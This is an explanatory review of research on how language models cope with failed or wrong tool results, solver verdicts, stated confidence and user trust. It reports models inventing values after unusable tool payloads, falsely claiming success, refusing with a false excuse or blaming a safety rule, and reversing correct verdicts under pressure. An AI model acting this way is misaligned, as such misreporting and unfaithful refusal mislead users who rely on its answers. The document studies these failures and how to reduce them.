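When a tool signals that it has failed, the right response depends on the cause. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) compiles more than 55 examples of tool failures, with a recovery action for each. If a server has a temporary fault, the model should retry after increasingly long pauses and give up after three or four attempts. If the request was malformed, the model should correct it. If the model lacks permission, it should stop and report the problem, because retrying can't help.

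The second payload has a success status but no route. A reliable system treats this as a failure too and either retries or tells the user that the tool returned nothing. It should not say that no route exists unless, by the tool's description, an empty result means that.

The third payload is wrong but plausible, perhaps because the tool has a bug. The model can catch such an error only by comparing the payload with something it knows or can work out. Adding up the road times would not expose this error, because A-B-D-E does take 12 minutes, though it would expose a payload that gave 14 minutes for the correct route. To reject this payload, the model would have to find a faster route itself.

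### A calculator that gives wrong answers

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how models respond when a tool returns a plausible but wrong value. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), along with a calculator's result. The result was either correct or altered by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign. The table shows how many problems each model solved. The scores without a calculator are the best of three ways of asking.

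| Model | No calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than with no calculator. They tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it, even on problems they could solve alone.

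When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised its accuracy with the broken calculator from 46% to 81%. Gemini 1.5 was already at 93% and rose to 95%.

### A success status with nothing usable

In the calculator test, a model could ignore the tool and do the sum itself. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) removed that option by using 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as bank accounts, stock records and flights. Each requires an exact value that only the tool could supply. The software forces the model to call the tool, and every call, including retries, returns the same unusable payload, so the only honest response is to report the failure.

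Suppose a user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value #Zx!!. Sethi and colleagues sort the possible replies into four groups:

| Label | What the model tells the user |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned an unreadable value, so the balance isn't available |
| Unfaithful refusal | The model has no ability to look up balances |
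| Hedged response | The balance seems to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30, or the balance is #Zx!! |

The refusal is unfaithful because looking up balances is exactly what this tool does. Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals dishonest, without claiming that the model intends to deceive anyone:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all trials

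A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the labels. The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, was written in the style of a deployed product and required the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Sethi and colleagues left 336 questions out of the main analysis because the tool did not offer what those questions asked for, so a refusal would have been truthful.

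On the remaining 688 questions, 97 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and all but one of these were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the kind of failure. Each row below covers 86 questions. The neutral prompt leaves out the instruction to rely on the tool's value but is otherwise identical.

| Payload | Status | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by [REDACTED] | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
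| Value corrupted, such as #Zx!! | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Value out of date or unavailable | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Under the deployment prompt, none of the model's 172 responses to signalled failures was dishonest. Across the six types of unsignalled failure, an average of about 19% of responses were dishonest. The balance was unavailable in both cases, so the difference came from whether the payload signalled the failure. The model was dishonest most often when the payload contained something in place of the value, even just a placeholder.

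The dishonest rate probably overstates how often a user would be misled. A reply that the balance is #Zx!! counts as a fabrication, but most people would see that something had gone wrong. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is much more dangerous because it looks plausible.

*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) found a higher rate of fabrication when tools returned empty, null or malformed payloads with a success code. Two frontier and two open models treated these payloads as real data in 56.6% of valid responses overall. Adding ordinary safety language to the system prompt raised the share of responses that falsely blamed a safety rule from 0.25% to 3.95%. The two studies used different tools and definitions, so the gap between 56.6% and 19% doesn't show which models are more honest.

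Developers often build on an agent framework, ready-made software that runs a model and its tools and may supply the system prompt. Sethi and colleagues audited nine of these frameworks and found no instructions in their prompts for handling a tool error or an unusable result. When they tested three of the prompts, the dishonest rate was 24.67% with CrewAI's, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. The CrewAI and LlamaIndex figures come from a simpler, single-turn procedure, so they are not directly comparable to the 14.10% above.

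### Making the model declare OK or FAILED

When a failure was signalled to the model, it reported the failure honestly, so Sethi and colleagues tried making it flag unsignalled failures too. They instructed it to begin every answer with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text.

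This cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, or 6 responses out of 688. Responses improved on 92 questions and got worse on one. Two other instructions helped less: telling the model to verify the payload, without giving it a failure status to declare, reduced the rate to 6.54%, and replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its result reduced it to 4.51%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model mainly needed an approved alternative to answering.

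The declaration also worked with the framework prompts, though less completely. On subject areas not used to choose the instruction, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

The status line has a fixed format, so ordinary software can read it and block or flag the answer. More than 99.6% of responses marked FAILED were honest reports. When the model left the line out, it fabricated an answer almost half the time, so software should treat a missing line as a warning too.

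However, every payload in this test was unusable, so a model that always declared FAILED would have earned a perfect score. The test didn't measure how often the instruction makes a model reject a good payload. A developer would need to measure that before relying on the instruction.

Most of the evidence also comes from one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge belongs to the same model family, which could bias its labels because language models tend to rate text like their own more highly. One person checked the judge's labels on a sample of 30 responses and agreed with 94.4% of those in scope.

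Sethi and colleagues ran part of the study on three more models: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B. Compared with the neutral prompt, the deployment prompt raised fabrication in all three, by 17.5, 6.2 and 15.3 points. An instruction to verify the payload reduced fabrication in all three, but the reduction was statistically significant in only two. These runs did not include the OK or FAILED declaration, so its effect on other models is unknown. None of the study's four models is a current frontier model.

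### Plausible wrong values in the middle of a task

A wrong result is harder for a model to handle when it looks normal and the task has several steps. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks in simulated systems for work such as booking travel, trading and managing files. In each trial with a fault, software disrupted one tool call and let later calls work normally. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: the call timed out, the tool was missing, or the tool rejected the call because an input had been renamed. In the fourth kind, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

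Kraishan ran 1,920 trials, including 384 with no fault, and excluded any in which a planned fault never occurred. He separately measured whether the model treated the result as a problem, whether it changed its next action, and whether it recovered.

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the simulated system's final state after a run with faults to the state the same model reached in a run without them. This comparison needs a baseline because the same model can finish a task differently each time. Two runs without faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

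| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

Models treated 91.3% of the signalled failures as problems, compared with 58.8% of the wrong values. The three signalled faults call for different repairs but had almost identical detection rates, which suggests that models reacted mainly to the error message. Models did notice many of the wrong values, since they reported problems in only 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

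Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The 60.4% recovery rate for wrong values may overstate how well models handle them, because it measures only the state of the simulated system. If a model reads a wrong balance and passes it on to the user, nothing in the system changes and the trial can still count as recovered.

Each model family included one model that reasoned at length before acting and one that did not. The reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered at about the same rate. The difference in detection was largest for Qwen and not statistically reliable for DeepSeek, so these three pairs of models can't show that reasoning generally makes models worse at detecting faults.

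Kraishan also told two Claude models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected. This barely changed how often they detected wrong values, from 60.6% to 59.6%. He suggests that such a general reminder may help less when the model is also carrying out a plan than when it judges a single result, as in the calculator test.

The detection figures depend on what the models wrote. If a model noticed a fault and worked around it without comment, the fault counted as undetected. A language model labeled the trials, and its yes-or-no labels matched a person's in 85.9% of a sample.

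### What happens when the fault persists

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks that each require a chain of simulated tools. They ran each task without faults and with four kinds of fault. The tool returned either an error or a wrong value, and the fault either went away after the first call or persisted. For a persistent fault, the model had to switch to another tool or, if none existed, stop. The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed properly, with and without a prompt that warned them about tool failures and described how to recover.

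| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.00% | 76.25% | 71.25% | 68.75% |
| Error, first call only | 49.00% | 75.50% | 59.75% | 65.25% |
| Error, persistent | 27.00% | 39.50% | 30.00% | 42.50% |
| Wrong value, first call only | 5.75% | 27.75% | 6.75% | 43.25% |
| Wrong value, persistent | 6.00% | 25.25% | 9.00% | 34.00% |

Without the warning, both models failed more than 90% of the tasks in which a tool returned a wrong value. Some of the injected values should have been easy to reject, such as a negative number of items in stock.

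Even with the warning, the nine models recovered from 81.4% of temporary errors but only about 28% of temporary wrong values. Calling the tool again would have fixed either problem, so the models' main difficulty was noticing that something was wrong. For persistent faults, they recovered from 38.1% of errors and about 18% of wrong values.

The warning was more effective than Kraishan's reminder to check each result, perhaps because the warning also described what to do after a failure. Similarly, Sethi and colleagues found that an instruction to verify helped less than one that gave the model a failure status to declare. The three studies used different models and tasks, however, so this is only a plausible explanation.

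Recovery from tool faults may improve only slowly as models get larger. Among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery. Six models are too few to establish a general rule. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) found in *ToolRobustBench* that disturbed tool output was the main bottleneck for seven models, ahead of changes to the tool's interface, the user's request or the running environment.

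### Training models to recover

PALADIN trains models to recover from tool failures. Vuddanti and colleagues inserted errors into recorded tool-use sessions and had GPT-5 write recovery steps, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. When a tool fails in use, the system also looks up the most similar failure in its list of examples and applies the recovery action listed for it.

With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, recovery from tool failures rose from 23.75% to 89.86% (89.68% in the paper's results table). The model falsely claimed success after about 17% of failures, down from 71%. The trained system took more steps, about 3.2 per task instead of 2.1.

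Training does not explain the whole gain. When Vuddanti and colleagues removed the lookup, recovery fell to 61.4%. A comparison system that chose from prepared recovery actions reached 76.34%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving a model specific instructions for each known error.

GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the same model influenced the training examples, the test and the scores. Many of the failures on the list return an error code, so the high recovery rate is weak evidence that the model would recover from a wrong value that looks plausible.

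In *Failure makes the agent stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models to repair their own faulty calls. They damaged correct sequences of calls by changing the order, repeating a call, using the wrong tool or corrupting the inputs. Each training example shows the faulty call and its error message, followed by a short diagnosis and the corrected call. They rewarded the model for a diagnosis that resembled the reference and for a call with exactly the right tool and inputs.

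Training raised repair rates, but they stayed low. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 4.7% of faulty calls on the first attempt, up from 0.7%. When it was given five attempts, at least one succeeded in 26.4% of cases, up from 6.8%. Qwen3-4B's first-attempt rate rose from 9.6% to 14.9%. Prompting Llama to diagnose its error, without training, raised its first-attempt rate only to 1.5%, so training accounts for some of the gain. But this method also starts from an error message, so it can't help when a faulty call appears to have worked.

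### Why models trust tool output

One likely explanation is that models usually learn tool use from examples in which the tool works. Schick and colleagues, for instance, trained Toolformer only on calls with helpful results, which rewards the model for continuing in line with what the tool returned. In PALADIN's tests, training Gemma on successful tool use alone raised its rate of recovery from tool failures only from 23.75% to 32.76%.

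Instructions can add to this trust. Sethi and colleagues' deployment prompt led to more fabrication than the neutral one in all four models. But 10.17% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses were dishonest even under the neutral prompt. The rate was 14.10% under the ordinary deployment prompt and 12.06% under a version that told the model more strongly to rely on the tool. Prompts that demand deference are therefore only part of the cause.

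The model also often has no estimate of its own to compare with the tool's result. In the calculator test, models caught wrong results more often on problems they could solve themselves. The larger models also rejected most wrong results on problems they could not solve, perhaps because a wrong sign or last digit can reveal an error. All five models were much worse at spotting errors when answers were above a million.

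This limits how much a model can check when it delegates a hard problem. People use solvers mostly for problems that the model can't solve reliably in text, which are also the problems where its own estimate is least useful as a check. For a private account balance, the model has no estimate. It can still reject #Zx!!, which is not an amount of money, but it can't tell whether $4,182.30 or $4,812.30 is the correct balance.

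### Rejecting a correct result

Models also make mistakes by distrusting correct results. Sun, Min and colleagues ran a second calculator test in which the models only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. When warned that the tool could be wrong, the smaller models rejected many correct results. When models reasoned step by step, most of their mistakes were false rejections, often because they had miscopied the equation.

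The researchers found the same problem in a simulated household robot that used a separate program to identify objects in images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to reject the program's output only if it contained a mistake that mattered for the task. The models rejected many acceptable outputs, and their accuracy was very low on outputs with no mistakes.

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) treats this kind of distrust as a failure. There, the tool's result contradicts something the model probably remembers from training, and the model should follow the tool. In the broken calculator test, the model should follow its own working instead. A model can't always tell from the tool's result which situation it is in, so a general instruction to trust or distrust tools will be wrong in one of them.

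The best policy depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let a₀ be the model's accuracy without the tool, a₁ its accuracy when the tool is right, and a₂ its accuracy when the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong on a share q of questions, using it improves accuracy when

(1 − q)a₁ + q·a₂ > a₀, or q < (a₁ − a₀) / (a₁ − a₂)

For GPT-3.5 with the calculator, this limit is (98.7 − 85.3) / (98.7 − 22.7), or about 18%. So even a model that copies most wrong results would still do better with a calculator that fails one time in ten, as long as right and wrong results affect it as they did in the test. For Gemini 1.5, which caught more errors, the limit is about 55%.

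When tools are usually right, most of the errors a model reports in their results will be false alarms. Suppose a tool returns a plausible wrong value in 1% of calls, and a model questions results at the rates Kraishan measured. Out of 10,000 results, 100 are wrong, and the model questions about 59 of them. It also questions about 2,650 of the 9,900 correct results, so only about 2% of the results it questions are wrong. Kraishan counted any reply that treated the result as a problem, even if it didn't reject the result outright, and the false alarm rate will differ between systems.

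False alarms matter less if responding to them takes little work. In ToolMaze, the warning about tool failures lowered success on tasks without faults by only about half a point on average across the nine models, so some extra caution need not do much harm. Repeating a call is often easy and can fix a temporary fault, while discarding the result and answering in text may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. But repeating the call can't expose a bug in an ordinary solver, which will return the same wrong route each time.

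## Can a user tell from the answer that something went wrong?

Suppose a driver asks for the quickest way from A to E and gets this reply: "I ran a route solver. The quickest route is A-C-B-D-E, which takes 11 minutes, and I'm 95% confident." This is correct on the original road network. If the model has reversed the one-way street between B and C, the driver gets the same reply, but the route is illegal.

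Apart from the answer itself, a user can judge only by the explanation, the stated confidence and whether the system used a tool. These help only if they differ between right and wrong answers.

### Explanations get thinner when code supplies the answer

In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested how a code interpreter changes a model's reasoning. They used a language model to select 1,679 competition mathematics problems that Python can help with but can't fully solve by itself. Seven models then attempted 1,000 of these with and without the interpreter.

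Fatahi Bayat and colleagues scored the reasoning only on problems with a correct final answer, using three measures. GPT-5 compared the two solutions in random order and chose the one with fewer errors in logic, assumptions, strategy and arithmetic. It also identified which steps of a reference solution were missing. A smaller model, trained on about 800,000 labeled mathematical steps, judged whether each step was sound.

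| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | Reasoning preferred without code | Reasoning preferred with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% | 45.4% |
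| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 58.6% |

According to the paper's summary, code raised accuracy by up to 19.3 points, while the reasoning without code won up to 41.5% more often. These figures seem to come from different models. The 19.3-point gain is o4-mini's, and its reasoning also did slightly better with code. The 41.5% matches GPT-4.1 mini (58.6 / 41.4 = 1.415), which became slightly less accurate with code. On average, accuracy rose by 5.5 points, and GPT-5 preferred the reasoning without code by 52.4% to 47.6%.

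That is a small difference, and Claude Opus 4 clearly shows the opposite. The other two measures are more consistent across models. With code, all seven models left out more of the reference steps (48.8% on average, up from 46.2%), and six of the seven had lower scores for the soundness of their steps. However, a missing step isn't always a fault, since a problem can have several valid solutions.

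Arithmetic mistakes became less common with code, but errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all cases. In a typical example, a problem asks for the smallest value over infinitely many cases. The model runs a program on some of them and presents the smallest value it finds as the answer for all. Readers are probably less likely to notice these errors than a wrong sum, which anyone can redo.

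The preference for reasoning without code also generally grew with the number of tool calls. Harder problems may need more calls, so this doesn't prove that the calls made the reasoning worse.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read 70 solutions that had correct answers but looked especially weak on their measures. In 54.3% of them, the model had used computation in place of necessary reasoning. Weaker models often used phrases like "systematic checks show" when they did this. GPT-5, a stronger model, did not, so a reader who looks for such phrases will miss the problem in its solutions.

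### Training a model to explain more

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first was a sentence in the prompt telling the model to treat code results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. In 52.7% of comparisons, GPT-5 rated the resulting solutions above code-assisted solutions produced without that sentence, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

The second was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Here, GPT-4.1 wrote the better response with the added sentence in its prompt, then produced the worse one by rewriting part of that solution to rely on code output and skip steps. Both versions kept the same intermediate and final results, so the model could learn only from the difference in reasoning.

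GPT-5 preferred the solutions produced after training in 58.2% of comparisons, and the share of missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points, or 6 problems out of 1,000. The soundness score for individual steps fell from 85.9% to 83.3%, so the training made explanations more complete without making each step more reliable.

### When a program is justification enough

One could reply that none of this matters if the answer is right. A user doesn't need a long explanation of why A-C-B-D-E is the quickest route if Dijkstra's algorithm has been proved correct and the program ran it correctly. A search through every case is also a proof, even if the model describes it in one line.

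This reply is convincing for many problems people give to solvers, but it's weaker for the problems in *From Proof to Program*, which were chosen because code alone doesn't settle them. A program that checks the first thousand whole numbers proves nothing about the rest, even if its answer is right. The explanation also matters when the user wants to learn the method or apply it to a new case.

A program can show where an answer came from more accurately than prose can. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) measured whether models' answers followed from intermediate results, such as the entries in a marking rubric. When the models calculated the final answer themselves, it often didn't match those results. Using a tool for that last calculation nearly eliminated the mismatch, although the smallest Llama model still had trouble making a correct tool call.

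A program helps justify an answer only if it actually computes that answer and the user can inspect it. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a program that only printed a finished itinerary, which gives the user no reason to trust the itinerary. A sound program for the wrong network doesn't justify its answer either.

### From the solver's verdict to a sentence

Suppose the driver asks whether 11 minutes is the best possible time. The model can ask a solver for a route that takes less than 11 minutes. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such route exists. The model then has to turn this negative result into the correct answer, "yes", and the solver can't check whether it does.

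In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) use "narration" for the last step, in which the model reports the solver's verdict to the user. Their central point is that a solver's guarantee does not extend to the text the user reads. Even a certificate covers only the solver's verdict on the formula, not the sentence that reports it.

One study tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters on small yes-or-no logic problems. Under neutral conditions, the models reported the verdict they were given almost perfectly. The only reversals were 4 by Llama 3.1 8B, out of 240 cases. A separate test pressured four of the models to give the opposite answer. Llama then contradicted the correct verdict 62% of the time, Qwen 2.5 14B 23% and Gemma 3 12B 17%, while GPT-OSS-20B never did. A user who doubts a correct answer may therefore talk some models out of it.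 Hostile text that reaches the model when it reports the verdict can also reverse the answer.

In some wrong replies, the AI system quotes the solver's verdict correctly and then draws the opposite conclusion. Software that checks only the quoted verdict will miss these errors, so it also needs to compare the conclusion with the verdict. Software that can do this can also write the conclusion itself, as Huang and Deng recommend for yes-or-no questions. This is similar to the fixed rule that Pan and colleagues could use to report results. Longer answers with advice or trade-offs are harder to produce by rule.

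Models also leave out correct results without any pressure. In *ToolFailBench*, which covers 750 questions that need a lookup tool, 17 of 19 models called the tool but didn't use its result on 0.67% to 5.48% of questions. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 11.17% and the 8B version on 30.43%. The rates may be lower for ordinary results, which don't contradict what a model remembers.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, found the same problem with code. In one example, the model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model reported 18, which it had reached in its own reasoning.

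Xu and colleagues had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the reasoning contradicted the tool's result. They also tested four models on four sets of problems and found that, in every combination, at least 15% of the errors occurred when the tool's result was correct but the model ignored it. These were small open models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest ones. Still, a reply can include a true statement that the model ran a program and an answer that the program never produced.

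### How far stated confidence can be trusted

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts N answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b. If a model states 90% confidence in all its answers and 60% are right, its error is 0.30.

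In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a deterministic tool such as a code interpreter improves calibration more than a noisy one such as web search. They used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with search for factual questions and code for mathematics problems. They compared the model without tools, the same model prompted to use a tool, and a version trained to use it. To see whether confidence gives any warning of mistakes, they averaged the stated confidence on the questions that all three versions got wrong.

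| Questions | Tool | Accuracy without tool | Accuracy after tool training | Confidence when wrong, without tool | Confidence when wrong, after tool training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.879 |
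| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because a faulty program often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. If so, code should lower confidence mainly when the program reports an error.

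Even with code, the model was almost 90% confident when it was wrong, so its confidence would not warn a user. The choice of tool may not explain the whole contrast between the search and code results, because the search questions were factual and the code questions were mathematical.

Larger models show the same pattern with search. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer 783 factual questions and state their confidence, in runs from August 2026. Search made the models more accurate, raising GPT-5 from 75.5% to 90.7% and Sonnet 4.6 from 73.1% to 86.8%. But it worsened calibration across the models, so their stated confidence became a less accurate guide to which answers to trust.

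Coding agents, which can run programs, are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 Codex succeeded on 35% of its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%, and all three overestimated their chances. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found overconfidence with three different ways of obtaining estimates from agents. The estimates were still useful for ranking, so an answer with 95% confidence is more likely to be right than one with 70%, though neither number can be read as the probability that the answer is right.

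### Training models to state honest confidence

A model can learn to do better if training rewards honest confidence. Let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A simple rule gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of q:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

The weakness of this rule is that an answer with q = 0 earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers with no confidence. When Xuan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model with search under this rule, its calibration error on Natural Questions was 0.091, compared to 0.528 with ordinary training. But its accuracy was only 22.3%, compared to 43.1%.

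A revised rule gave every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. Accuracy rose to 45.5%, with a calibration error of 0.303. For a model that used code on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, the new rule lowered calibration error only from about 0.69 to 0.52, and the model was still far too confident.

A model's token probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Xu and colleagues took the highest probability the model assigned at each position in its program, p₁ to pₙ, and combined them:

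C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

A single uncertain token lowers this average more than it lowers an ordinary one. For nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.10, it is about 0.79, while the ordinary average is 0.90. If C was above a set threshold, their system prompted the model to accept the program's result, and otherwise to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across eight open models. But the score reflects the model's confidence in its code, so it can be high even when the program solves the wrong problem.

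### What it means that a tool ran

A notice such as "ran code" shows that a call took place, but not whether the formalisation was right, whether the call returned anything usable or whether the model used the result. Sethi and colleagues showed that a model can even invent a value after a failed call. In Tong and colleagues' main experiment, executed code did far better than text but still failed about half the time, so the notice is only some evidence that an answer is right.

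A high number of tool calls can be a warning sign. When Kale let the models decide whether to search, GPT-5 mini was right on 94.3% of the questions it answered without searching, 85.7% after one search and 65.2% after two. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 78.6%, 77.7% and 35.1%. This is probably because the models searched again when a question was hard or the first search had failed, not because the extra searches caused errors. A user who takes a long list of searches as a sign of thoroughness may therefore put the most trust in the answers most likely to be wrong.

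### How people respond to these signals

No study appears to have tested whether people trust an answer more when they see that a solver produced it. The closest experiment is in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where thirty people judged plans for a robot that moves balls between rooms. The plans came from either a planning solver, which was always right, or GPT-4o, which was right half the time. The planners had neutral names such as "Planner A", so participants could not tell which one was a solver.

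Participants rated their trust in the solver at 5.68 out of 7 and in GPT-4o at 3.97 before learning whether a plan was right. They could therefore tell good plans from bad ones to some extent, perhaps because the plans were short enough to follow step by step. People can't easily check a whole hospital's timetable that way. Each participant saw two plans from every planner, so feedback on the first may also have influenced the second rating.

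Explanations improved people's judgements of GPT-4o's plans from 1.52 correct out of 2 to 1.76, but had little effect on trust. The improvement is hard to interpret, because participants could read in the explanations whether the plan was right before they judged it. In another condition, participants could ask GPT-4o to revise part of its plan. Their trust rose slightly and their judgements got slightly worse, though neither change was statistically significant.

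Other studies suggest that people judge answers better from evidence than from a model's explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a full document, a few retrieved passages or a language model's explanation. With the passages, they were about as accurate as with the full document and took less time. Participants who used the explanations were also faster, but they relied on them too much and made more mistakes, especially with long answers.

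In the road problem, the network that the solver received is the equivalent of a source passage. If the reply lists a one-way street from C to B, a driver who knows the street can spot the mistake. A fluent description of the route gives the driver much less to check. Some users already value this kind of independent check. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language that can check proofs about code. Seven trusted ChatGPT, and two of those said one reason was that they could check its suggestions with Dafny.

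Showing people evidence doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that displays the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. The 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly.

Many users won't look at the evidence. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of 192 users, found that people often checked answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. Most people would probably treat a request for a route across town as an everyday question.

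## Why do these systems fail abruptly?

A user who can't tell whether an answer is right will probably judge it by the system's record, trusting the next trip plan because the last fifty were correct. This is reliable only if accuracy changes gradually from one problem to the next, and with solvers it often doesn't.

A simple model shows the contrast with unaided reasoning. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a language model working in text gets each step right with probability q, and a single wrong step spoils the answer. The chance of a right answer after n steps is then:

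P(text) = qⁿ

With q = 0.999, this is 0.90 at 100 steps and 0.37 at 1,000.

A delegated problem goes through the same few stages however large it is. Say the model picks the right tool 98% of the time, formalises the problem correctly 92% of the time, gets a proper result back 99% of the time and reports it correctly 98% of the time:

c = 0.98 × 0.92 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.875

The system keeps this success rate until the problem passes some limit, such as the solver's time limit, and then returns nothing. Text is more accurate below about 134 steps, and the tool is more accurate from there up to the limit.

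Both formulas rest on strong assumptions. The formula for text assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. The formula for delegation multiplies four rates, which is valid only if the stages fail independently or if each rate is conditional on the earlier stages succeeding. If the same problems tend to cause failures at several stages, the failures overlap and the true c is higher than 0.875.

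Treating c as constant also assumes that formalisation doesn't get harder as the problem grows. That is reasonable if the tool loads the road network itself. But if the model has to copy 1,000 roads and gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it copies the whole network correctly only 37% of the time. Delegation then becomes less reliable as the problem grows, just as solving it in text does.

### Do errors in text add up steadily?

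Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested how accuracy falls with length. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 eight repetitive tasks, including list reversal and arithmetic, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula that assumes errors are independent did not fit the results well.

They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens. The model produces a wrong token only once the accumulated error passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two directions, it reduces to:

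accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·n²))

The table compares the two formulas, with r chosen so that they agree at 1,000 steps. The last column shows the delegated system described above, with a limit at 3,000 steps.

| Steps | Text, independent errors | Text, accumulating errors | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.875 |
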